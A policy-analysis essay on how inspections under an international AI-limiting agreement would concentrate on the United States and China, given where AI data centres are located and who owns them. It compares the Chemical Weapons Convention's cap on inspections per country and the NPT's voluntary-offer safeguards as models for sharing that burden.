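# Concentration of AI inspection burden on the United States and China

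## Where AI computing is located and what inspection costs a country

An international agreement to limit the most capable AI systems would need a way to check that each country complies. Arms control agreements usually rely on inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The equivalent facility for AI is the large data centre, one or more buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers.

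Inspections under an AI agreement would be concentrated in the few countries where the computing sites are. Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and something like a tenth or a seventh is in China. An agreement with 150 members could therefore send most of its inspectors to these two countries, with several visits to the United States for each visit to China. A country's inspection burden includes the number of visits, the days inspectors spend on the premises, the working time lost and the secrets put at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention caps the number of inspections a country must accept in a year. An AI agreement would need its own rule on inspection burden, and the choice of rule depends on where the chips are.

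### Why inspectors would go to data centres

AI chips are much harder to move or hide than trained models or the ideas behind them. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that fits on a few drives, and people can carry the ideas in their heads. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of several hundred large AI computing systems, estimated that the largest one known in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 Nvidia chips, hardware worth about $7 billion, and a power demand of about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 American households use. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that because computing power is a bounded physical resource, governments can track its location and ownership in ways they cannot track data.

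Much of that tracking needs no inspector. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that finds and measures these sites, analysts can recognise a modern AI data centre in satellite pictures by its outdoor cooling equipment, row of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the chips inside can draw. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

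Inspectors may need to go inside data centers because pictures don't show what the chips are doing, and often don't show who is using them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would let countries keep running existing AI services but forbid dangerous new training. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would check them on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on the hardware. It proposes joint monitoring of the entrances through which chips come and go, which it rates as feasible within two years, and cameras pointed at the chips, so that nobody can add, remove or modify any unseen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks for hidden rooms that could house undeclared chips, and a test of whether declared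 workloads are plausible. For example, it would be suspicious if a big AI company said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a lighter form of inspection. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks there, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. For the host country, this is a far lighter burden than resident inspectors with access to workloads, and the difference matters as much to the total burden as the number of visits does.

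All of these schemes assume that dangerous training happens in large data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. If that continues, a list of large data centers will miss more and more of the dangerous training.

In this kind of agreement, a declared site is a facility that a country must report and that inspectors may visit. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site that requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection is a visit that one country requests because it suspects another of cheating, and it may be to an undeclared site, such as a warehouse with an unusually large substation. The coverage rate is the number of inspections in a year divided by the number of declared sites. A country with 40 declared sites that receives 20 inspections a year has a coverage rate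 of 50%, or an average of one visit per site every two years.

Routine inspections would fall mostly on the United States, because most declarable sites are there. Challenge inspections would target sites under suspicion. Chinese computing is much more opaque to outsiders than American computing, so China might well face more challenge inspections than its share of the chips would suggest.

### Where the chips are

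Most writing on this subject repeats a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Epoch AI looked for every cluster that left a public trace and added up the advertised top speed of its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses the same data, estimates that the data cover 10–20% of the world total, with about half of Meta's computing and none of Apple's. Adding a single system could shift the overall distribution, but the paper considers the country shares robust after checking them against other data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same source and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

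A newer estimate, from the chip imports database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses global customs records and domestic production instead of searching for buildings, so it aims to cover all the world's chips rather than a sample. According to the results, published in October 2026, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use very different methods, so their close agreement on the American share gives more confidence in that figure. They agree less on the Chinese share, which the earlier estimate put at 15%.

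Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Customs records show signs of this smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

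AI computing power is divided more unevenly by owner than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That is less than the share of any one of the top American hyperscalers, the technology companies that lead in building data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%. Its database draws on sales by five chipmakers, lists a significant minority of chips under "other", and excludes smuggled chips. Including smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8% if the median smuggling estimate is right.

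China's share of AI computing also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative part of a scenario about European AI policy, uses the same ownership data and puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts (GW). Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's share is larger when measured by power.

| What the figure measures | Date | United States | China | US share as a multiple of China's | Source |
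|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power delivered since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | 13 or more | Epoch AI |
| AI power capacity, forecast | 2031 | a bit under 70% | about 15% | between 4 and 5 | Europe 2031 |

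The United States would carry five to thirteen times China's share of the inspection burden, depending on which of these measures the treaty uses.

### Counting sites

Inspectors visit sites, but none of the figures above is a count of sites. The nearest thing to a public list is Epoch AI's data centre database, which had 99 sites at the end of November 2026, with a combined 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fifteen of them were in Texas, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

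This list is not a reliable guide to national shares. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data from when it held 86 sites, notes that only three were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can confirm. Permits are harder to find outside the United States. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, while American ones stand in the open. Sites under 100 MW are missed in every country. Nobody outside the Chinese government can therefore say with much confidence how many declared sites China would have, which makes it hard to set a quota.

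One well-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to nearly 1.5 million, which lowers Horinger's percentage to 5.5%. Horinger's electrical power is 14% of Colossus 2's.

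A treaty that required countries to declare every site above 100 MW would cover Horinger, but one that set the threshold at 100,000 H100-equivalents would not, at least until another building opens. Epoch AI expects that to happen in late December 2026 and to bring the site to 104,000. Because the choice of unit can determine whether a site must be declared, negotiators could justifiably spend a long time on it.

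The number of visits also isn't proportional to computing power, because sites vary in size. At the same coverage rate, Colossus 2 and Horinger would receive the same number of inspections, although one has 18 times the computing power of the other. If China spreads its chips over more and smaller sites than the United States does, it will receive more visits per chip, and the burden measured in visits will be less lopsided than the table suggests. The imbalance in inspector days would probably fall between the imbalances in computing power and visits, since larger sites take longer to check.

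An agreement that restricted only AI training would still need inspectors at some sites intended for other uses. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, describes a site that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend chips planned and an eventual scale of about a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference (answering users' requests) and has no current plans to train on them. Inspectors would have to confirm that those plans had not changed.

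### Location, owner and user

A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, may belong to a company from one country and serve a company from another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and classifies them by the operator's nationality where known. American companies ran 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment value, which the study used as a proxy for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share by value was 56%. Chinese companies ran 8% of all the projects and accounted for 5% of the value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. The Chinese figures are probably too low.

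A state can claim authority over a data centre because it is on the state's land (the territorial principle) or because one of the state's companies runs it (the nationality principle). The nationality principle interests Richardson and colleagues because it gives Washington influence over computing abroad, but it could also increase the American inspection burden. If an agreement assigned each site to its operator's country, the United States would be responsible for most of the 72% of AI computing on its own territory plus perhaps half of the rest, or about 85% of the world total by a crude estimate. Assigning sites by territory is simpler, because inspectors need the consent of the state they enter. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would then host inspections of American-run sites on its land, though the American company would still have its equipment inspected.

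The user of the chips may be a fourth party. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* describes Chinese developers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, using large volumes of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. China's share of computing does not include these chips, whether it is measured by location or by ownership. Under a purely territorial rule, a developer that trained abroad would add no inspection visits to its home country's total, whether it was a Chinese company or an American one renting in the Gulf.

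### Whether the concentration is rising or falling

The share of AI computing located in the United States has barely changed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts it at about 70% at the start of 2019 and 75% in March 2025, and the customs-based figure of 72% falls between the two. In the same study, China's share rose from 20% to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%, though the study notes that the peak may be an effect of thin data. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five big American companies held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

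Europe 2031 expects the US share of AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, to fall slowly to a little under 70% by 2031, with China at 15%, Europe at about 5% and the rest of the world at 11%. The announced projects behind this forecast include 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates and several sites of a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but announced projects may not be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together had less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. They also estimate that a long war with Iran would drop the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries as a place to build. China's rise is also doubtful, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign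 memory chips. China could therefore have 15% of capacity in gigawatts but a much smaller share of actual computing power.

The number of countries with sites to declare depends on total AI capacity as well as on each country's share, and the total is growing fast. *Europe 2031* projects that world capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Countries outside the United States, China and Europe would then host 11 percent of it, or more than 40 GW, which is more than the whole world had in early 2026. If a treaty fixed its threshold for a declared site at today's scale, dozens of countries might have something to declare within five years, even if the American share barely changed. A threshold that rose with the size of the largest sites would keep the list short and American. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest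 site doubles every seven months and that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an annual declaration would be out of date before inspectors finished checking it.

### What a visit takes from the host

Visits are the easiest burden to count and the one that treaties usually limit. Each visit takes a fixed amount of work, whatever the size of the site. The host government must admit and escort the inspectors, and the company must take engineers off their work, brief them on what they may show, and cover up what they may not. Inspector days add to this burden and increase with the number of halls and racks to be checked.

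Inspections that interrupt computing cost a data centre revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $6.5 million a day. If revenue scales with power, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $65 million for each day it was shut down. The loss also depends on the inspection procedure, which negotiators can choose. Shutting down the whole 100 MW site for a day would cost about $6.5 million, while taking one rack in a hundred out of service would cost about $65,000. A long training run across a whole site is more sensitive to interruption than rented capacity is, but operators save their progress at intervals and routinely cope with failed machines.

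The harm from exposing secrets is harder to estimate. The most serious loss would be the weights of an unreleased model, since anyone who copies them has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that joint monitoring of a site's network traffic could reduce the risk of weights leaving improperly, although companies may also object to foreigners monitoring their traffic. Chip designs, cooling and network layouts, and commercial information are less sensitive than weights, but inspections could expose them too. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at any given site is often secret. A declaration of workloads would show inspectors who rents what and how much of it is used for training, so a single inspection could harm both the site's owner and its tenants.

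Escorts and downtime increase roughly in proportion to the number of visits, but a single careless visit could leak a set of model weights, and capping visits does little to prevent that. The United States, with most of the sites and most of the revenue, would bear several times China's burden in visits, days and lost income. China has a further exposure, because inspectors counting chips would find out how many Nvidia processors had reached its data centres in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these processors provide about a third of the computing power in the country.

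## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a cap on inspections per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies to check that they aren't making banned substances. It has 193 member countries, including China, India and the United States, which attached its own exemptions when it ratified in 1997. A few countries have most of the world's chemical plants, much as a few have most of the AI chips. Under the Convention's country cap, no member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of the most common kinds, however many plants it has.

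### What the inspectors visit

The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. A country may hold at most a tonne of these, for research, medicine or protection against attack. Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Most inspectable sites are "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make none of the listed chemicals but make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals. They matter because a government could switch some of their equipment to making weapons.

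The OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 inspectable industrial sites in 80 countries at the end of 2024, and none in the other 113 member countries. It carried out 200 industry inspections that year.

| Category | Inspectable sites | Countries with such sites | Inspections in 2024 | Share of sites inspected | Inspector days per inspection | Does the country cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 39% | 21 | No |
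| Schedule 2 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 18% | 18 | No |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 3% | 10 | Yes |
| OCPFs | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 3% | 8 | Yes |
| All | 5,072 | 80 | 200 | 4% | 11 | |

For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice, stay for no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to an extension, and see company records only with the host's agreement. At Schedule 2 sites, they can arrive after 48 hours' notice and stay for 96 hours.

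NACWC's *Verification*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, describes how the country hosts an inspection. Officials acknowledge notice of the inspection within an hour, tell the company, and send an advance team to help it prepare. The company then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours and opens its production and sales records so they can check whether the quantities add up. Obstructing an inspection is an offence under Indian law. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a permanent administration for the Convention, with agencies in the provinces and, in some areas with a large chemical industry, in cities and counties.

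### The formula

The cap appears in two identical paragraphs of the treaty's Verification Annex, one in the part on Schedule 3 and one in the part on OCPFs. In the text published by the OPCW, the inspections that a country receives in a calendar year under both parts together may not exceed three plus 5% of the sites it has declared under them, or 20, whichever is lower. For a country with N declared sites:

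cap = the lower of (3 + 0.05 × N) and 20

| Declared sites | 3 plus 5% of sites | Cap | Highest possible coverage rate | Years to visit every site once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 50 |

The cap rises by one inspection for every 20 additional sites, up to 340 sites. Above 340, the cap stays the same, so the share of sites that can be inspected falls as the industry grows. If a country's chemical industry grows from 500 sites to 1,000, its maximum number of inspections doesn't change, and each site is half as likely to be inspected.

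Low coverage makes cheating safer. Suppose a government hides illegal production at one of 1,000 declared sites, and inspectors visit 20 sites at random each year and would certainly detect the production if they visited the right one. They would have about an 18% chance of catching it within ten years. In a country with 20 sites and four inspections a year, the chance would be about 89%. This gap comes entirely from the cap. In practice the OPCW favours riskier plants rather than choosing purely at random, so the real odds would depend on where the government hid the work.

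Small countries stay well below the cap. The formula allows three inspections a year for a country with a single plant, but a separate rule limits any one site to two, and in practice such a plant may go years without a visit. Medium-sized countries can come close to the cap. Those with 100 to 150 sites each received seven to ten OCPF inspections in 2018, when the formula would have capped them at about eight to ten.

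The cap excludes Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections, challenge inspections (no member asked for one in 2024), and visits to old or abandoned chemical weapons. Schedule 2 sites can each be inspected up to twice a year, with no limit per country. The drafters therefore capped inspections in the categories with thousands of low-risk sites and left the OPCW free to visit the dangerous sites as often as the risk seemed to warrant.

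Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections, which the cap excludes, take more inspector time than capped ones. In 2024 they averaged about 19 inspector days each, against eight for inspections in the capped categories. As a result, the capped categories accounted for 74% of industry inspections but only 56% of inspector days. A country with many Schedule 2 plants could carry a heavy inspection burden without coming near its cap.

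### India and China at the limit

India publishes its inspections by year and category, so anyone can add up the ones that count.

| Year | Schedule 3 | OCPFs | Total under the cap | Schedules 1 and 2 | All industry inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5 | 14 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| 2013 | 5 | 14 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| 2014 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2015 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| 2016 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
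| 2017 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2018 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 2019 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 6 | 25 |

The total under the cap was 19 or 20 in six of these eight years and never went above 20. India must have had at least 340 declared sites in 2014 and 2017, because its cap would otherwise have been below 20. The drop to 12 in 2018 may be due to chance, since a computer picks the sites partly at random. The pandemic then cut the OPCW's industry inspections from 241 a year to about 80, and India's capped inspections fell to six in 2020 and one in 2021. By the end of November 2024, India's total for the year was back to 19.

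China's annual report on carrying out the Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, lists 11 inspections of Schedule 3 sites and nine of OCPFs in 2015, for a total of 20, which is the limit. In 2016 there were seven and 13, again totaling 20. Because China reached the limit in both years with a different mix of sites, the cap almost certainly determined its number of inspections.

The 2015 figures also show how inspections in one capped category reduce the number available for the other. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), the OPCW's budget for that year allowed for 19 Schedule 3 inspections worldwide. China received 11 of them, which left room for only nine inspections of its OCPFs, fewer than half as many as India had.

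China received more than 20 inspections in both 2015 and 2016 because the cap did not cover every type. Of its 36 inspections in 2015, seven at Schedule 2 sites and nine connected with chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China fell outside the cap. In 2016 it received 39, with 19 outside. Almost half of its inspections over the two years were not subject to the cap.

Abandoned weapons also make Chinese totals easy to misread. China counted 429 inspections by the end of 2015, but 100 of them concerned weapons abandoned by Japan. Those inspections are a real burden, but they result from war and don't depend on the size of China's chemical industry. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the yearbook of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. India had received 393 by the end of that November. China is well ahead, but its lead would be much larger if inspections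 of abandoned weapons were included.

### Where the surplus inspections go

The OPCW has a fixed number of inspections to carry out each year. When the computer picks more sites in a country than the cap allows, the OPCW moves the surplus to other countries, following the order of the draw. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2019) confirms that this happened in 2018. That year, the Asian group and the Western European and Others group, which includes the United States, together had about 89% of inspectable OCPFs and received about 77% of OCPF inspections.

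The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) makes the same comparison for 2022 and gives 90% of the sites and 83% of the inspections. The comparison uses planned inspections. The OPCW listed 162 OCPF inspections for 2022 and assessed the method on the full list, although it had budgeted for only 110.

Only the Asian group got relief in 2022, with 59% of the sites but 51% of the planned inspections. The Western group had 31% of the sites and 32% of the inspections. Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and 8% of the inspections, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 5% and 8%. A plant in Eastern Europe was about twice as likely to receive an inspection as a plant in Asia.

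Some of that difference comes from the way the computer weights countries, before the cap has any effect. The OPCW's statistics show what the cap adds. The OPCW calculated the correlation between the number of inspections in each country and the number of inspectable sites there, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the sites that the computer first selected for 2022, the correlation was 0.98. It fell to 0.89 after the OPCW applied the cap and moved the surplus. The final figures for the 2020 and 2021 plans were lower still, at 0.78 and 0.79.

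The cap stays at 20 whatever the OPCW's budget, so countries at the limit cannot receive more inspections in the capped categories. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation plans to increase industry inspections from 200 in 2025 to 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India was already at 19 when the worldwide total was 200. Unless the additional inspections are at Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites, nearly all of them must go to countries with smaller industries.

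This arrangement works because 80 countries have plants to inspect, so inspectors can always be sent elsewhere. Far fewer countries have frontier data centres, which would leave inspectors with fewer alternatives.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The cap sets only a maximum, so how inspections are divided between countries also depends on how the OPCW picks sites. Its members have argued about that since OCPF inspections began in 2000. The treaty calls for random selection, weighted by "equitable geographical distribution" and by what the OPCW knows about each site. It doesn't define "equitable", and the OPCW has tried several interpretations.

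At first, a computer picked a country, giving each one the same chance, and then picked a site inside it. With 80 countries and 160 inspections a year, each country would expect two. A country with one plant would have it inspected about twice a year, while in a country with 1,000 plants, each would be inspected about once in 500 years. This method treats governments equally, but a company's chance of inspection depends heavily on how many plants its country has. Inspectors keep returning to the same few plants while most of the world's industry goes unchecked.

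From 2008 the OPCW gave weight to the number of sites a country had and to how relevant they were to chemical weapons. India received an average of 1.4 OCPF inspections a year from 2003 to 2007 and 8.5 a year from 2008 to 2011. Growth in the OPCW's overall programme may explain part of the increase, but growth alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise that coincided with the change in method.

The weighting was a compromise. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the formula, which the OPCW had used since 2008. Each country receives points for geography:

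points = 1 + half the square root of its number of sites

A country with one site gets 1.5 points, a country with 100 gets 6, and a country with 900 gets 16. A country's share of all countries' points determines the geographical half of its chance of selection. A similar formula, which uses the relevance of its sites instead of their number, determines the other half. Based on the geographical half alone, a country with 900 sites can expect only about 11 times as many inspections as a country with one. The cap of 20 also protects large countries, but the square root in the points formula reduces their inspections even when they are far below the cap.

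By 2010 the complaint had changed. The members' review conference in 2008 and the OPCW's Executive Council in 2010 both wanted inspectors to spend more of their time at plants that could plausibly make weapons. The OPCW already gave every OCPF a relevance score, and in 2011 it revised the score to fit what inspectors had found. The score multiplies the number of plants at the site (raised to the power of 1.5) by factors for production volume, type of product and time since the last inspection. The result is multiplied by seven if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A never-inspected site with four plants, the highest factor for product and volume, and phosphorus chemistry would score 1,176, while a small single-plant site with none of these features would score 1.

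The OPCW sorted the uninspected sites within each country into three groups by score, and took 85% of first-time inspections from the top groups, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. Ranking every site in the world and inspecting those at the top would have moved inspections towards the countries with the most worrying plants. Under the OPCW's method, every country with enough sites has a top third, however harmless its industry. The OPCW could therefore promise that the division of inspections between countries would stay essentially the same, and that nobody would have to declare anything new. Both promises probably made the revision easier to accept.

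The revision, which took effect in 2012, improved targeting. High-scoring sites made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs in 2022 but received 40% of the planned inspections. However, the OPCW found that within each of the three groups, the score had little or no effect on which sites the computer picked.

Another complaint was that inspections were reaching fewer and fewer countries, a natural result of giving weight to the number of sites. In October 2011 the Executive Council responded by adopting guidelines. As Gulay and Forman summarise them, at least 50% of countries with inspectable sites, and if possible 60%, should receive an industry inspection each year. No country should go more than about eight years without one, and sites that inspectors have never visited should come first.

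The OPCW has met the 50% target more often than the 60% one. It selected 47 countries for OCPF inspections in 2016, 42 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. After it adjusted the method in 2019, the number rose to 46 in the 2020 plan. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%, including one due only for other kinds of industry inspection. In 2025 inspectors visited 39 countries. If 80 countries still had inspectable sites, that was just under half, and the OPCW missed even the 50% target.

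Spreading inspections across many countries costs more, because it is cheaper to inspect several plants on one trip and most such trips stay within one country. In 2024, 42 of the 54 trips that combined inspections did so. China accepted runs of five consecutive inspections in 2015 and pointed out that this saved the OPCW a lot of money. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General warned that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing that year's full inspection plan. A shortage of money gives the OPCW good reason to concentrate inspections in countries with many plants, while the guidelines favour spreading them out.

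### Is the burden evenly spread?

The Convention's industry inspections are spread unevenly across member countries. Dividing the 241 inspections in 2015 evenly among 80 countries would have given each about three, but India received 25 and China 27, together more than a fifth of the total. Their combined share was the same in 2016. From 2015 to 2024, India alone received about 10% of all industry inspections. More than half of the members have no inspectable plants and receive no industry inspections.

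The inequality reverses when inspections are measured per site. A country with one plant that is inspected every eight years has an annual coverage rate of 12.5%, while a country with 1,000 plants can't exceed 2% in the capped categories. An Indian or Chinese official can fairly complain that the country receives eight or nine times the average number of inspections, but a small country's official can fairly reply that its chemical companies are several times more likely to be inspected than their Asian competitors. The Convention's rules are a compromise between these positions. Nobody has shown that it is the right compromise, but the members seem to have found it acceptable.

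The small countries' complaint is getting stronger as the OPCW runs out of new sites to inspect in those countries. The OPCW reported in 2023 that three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected OPCFs left, and that another 15 would reach that point within a few years. Four or five countries would still have many. Four countries had between 50 and 350 uninspected sites in each of the three relevance groups, so the one with the most may have had around 1,000 in total.

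The OPCW would like to give priority to those sites, but the cap stops it from inspecting them any faster. The inspections it can't carry out there go to countries where inspectors have already visited nearly every plant, and some of those countries have objected to repeat visits. The 2019 adjustment made the computer less likely to pick a recently inspected plant again, but in a country with no uninspected plants, any inspection is still a repeat visit.

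Raising the cap would fix this, but the countries it protects would face more inspections. The members have not even agreed on how to choose sites, which is a smaller question. The OPCW introduced the 2008 method as an interim measure until they agreed on a permanent one, and it still described the revised version as interim in 2023. The treaty also lets members propose sites for inspection once they agree on a procedure, but the selection method has never taken such proposals into account. Agreement has not become easier since. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Daxue, the head of China's delegation to that November's conference of members, complaining that dialogue was shrinking and that the OPCW increasingly voted on matters it had once decided by consensus. If consensus remains the rule for inspections, China and India can each block a higher cap.

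## Nuclear safeguards: inspections that fall on countries without the weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has different inspection rules for two classes of countries, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has one set for all its members. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The treaty lets them keep their weapons and doesn't require them to accept any inspections. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material.

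In return, the treaty confirms the other members' right to civilian nuclear power and commits the weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. Under the IAEA's checks, called safeguards, each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure on site. They also leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only at particular facilities.

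### The objections of West Germany and Japan

The strongest objections came from industrial countries that were building nuclear power stations and hoped to export them. West German politicians and manufacturers feared that inspectors, some of them from the Soviet bloc, would take home the designs of new reactors and fuel plants. They also expected inspections to interrupt production and raise costs, while their American competitors, General Electric and Westinghouse, would have no inspectors. Japan had similar worries. India objected on principle to dividing countries into two classes.

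West Germany and its neighbours already had inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, and wanted to keep them. The eventual compromise let Euratom go on inspecting while the IAEA checked its findings. Japan then wanted terms as good as Euratom's.

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance, to the IAEA once the treaty's inspections began in other countries. Britain made a similar offer two days later. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says the offers were meant to ease concern about commercial disadvantage. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the same reason for the American agreement. Inspections under these offers were never likely to uncover cheating, since a country that may legally build bombs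 has no need to divert fuel from its power stations.

Turning the promises into working agreements took more than a decade. Britain's took effect in 1978, the American one in 1980, France's in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989. Japan had joined the treaty in 1976 and, according to its Nuclear Regulation Authority, concluded its inspection agreement in 1977. The two industrial countries with the most to lose therefore joined before the IAEA had inspected anything under a voluntary offer. The promise of equal treatment may have helped persuade them, but they had not yet seen it put into practice.

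### What the weapon states offered

Under a voluntary offer, the weapon state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses a few of them to inspect. The IAEA notes that these agreements cover "some or all" of each country's peaceful nuclear activities. The state can leave a facility off the list, and it can withdraw material from safeguards as the agreement allows. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) records that France, Russia, Britain and the United States withdrew nothing from the selected facilities that year. It doesn't include China in that statement, which implies that China withdrew some material.

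The same report lists what the IAEA considers when it chooses a facility:

- whether an inspection would satisfy a legal obligation from some other agreement
- whether inspectors would gain useful experience with new methods or equipment
- whether checking material before export would save work in the country that receives it

Suspicion of the host country is not on the list.

The IAEA chooses very few facilities in the five weapon states for safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace, drawing on the agency's annual report for 2022, lists ten: three each in Britain and France, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The American one was a storage facility, and none of the country's more than 90 working power reactors was on the list. Some of the chosen sites hold a great deal of material, however. In 2018 the five countries accounted for about 17% of all nuclear material under safeguards,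 measured by the number of bombs it could make.

The IAEA spends little on inspections under voluntary offers. It estimated that in 2018 it spent €4.6 million from its regular budget on safeguards in Britain, France and China together, less than it spent on South Korea alone. Voluntary contributions paid for the work in Russia and the United States. The inspectors also got some practical benefit, including a place to try out equipment. Critics usually object that voluntary offers use up scarce inspectors where there is little to find, and they are right that these visits reveal almost nothing about whether anyone is breaking the treaty.

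The IAEA has never had much reason to pay for full equality, though the added cost would perhaps have been lower than one might expect. In 2018, it made an average of 2.7 inspections per power reactor in the countries with good records. At that rate, covering about 100 American reactors would have added about 270 inspections to a worldwide total of 2,195, an increase of 12%.

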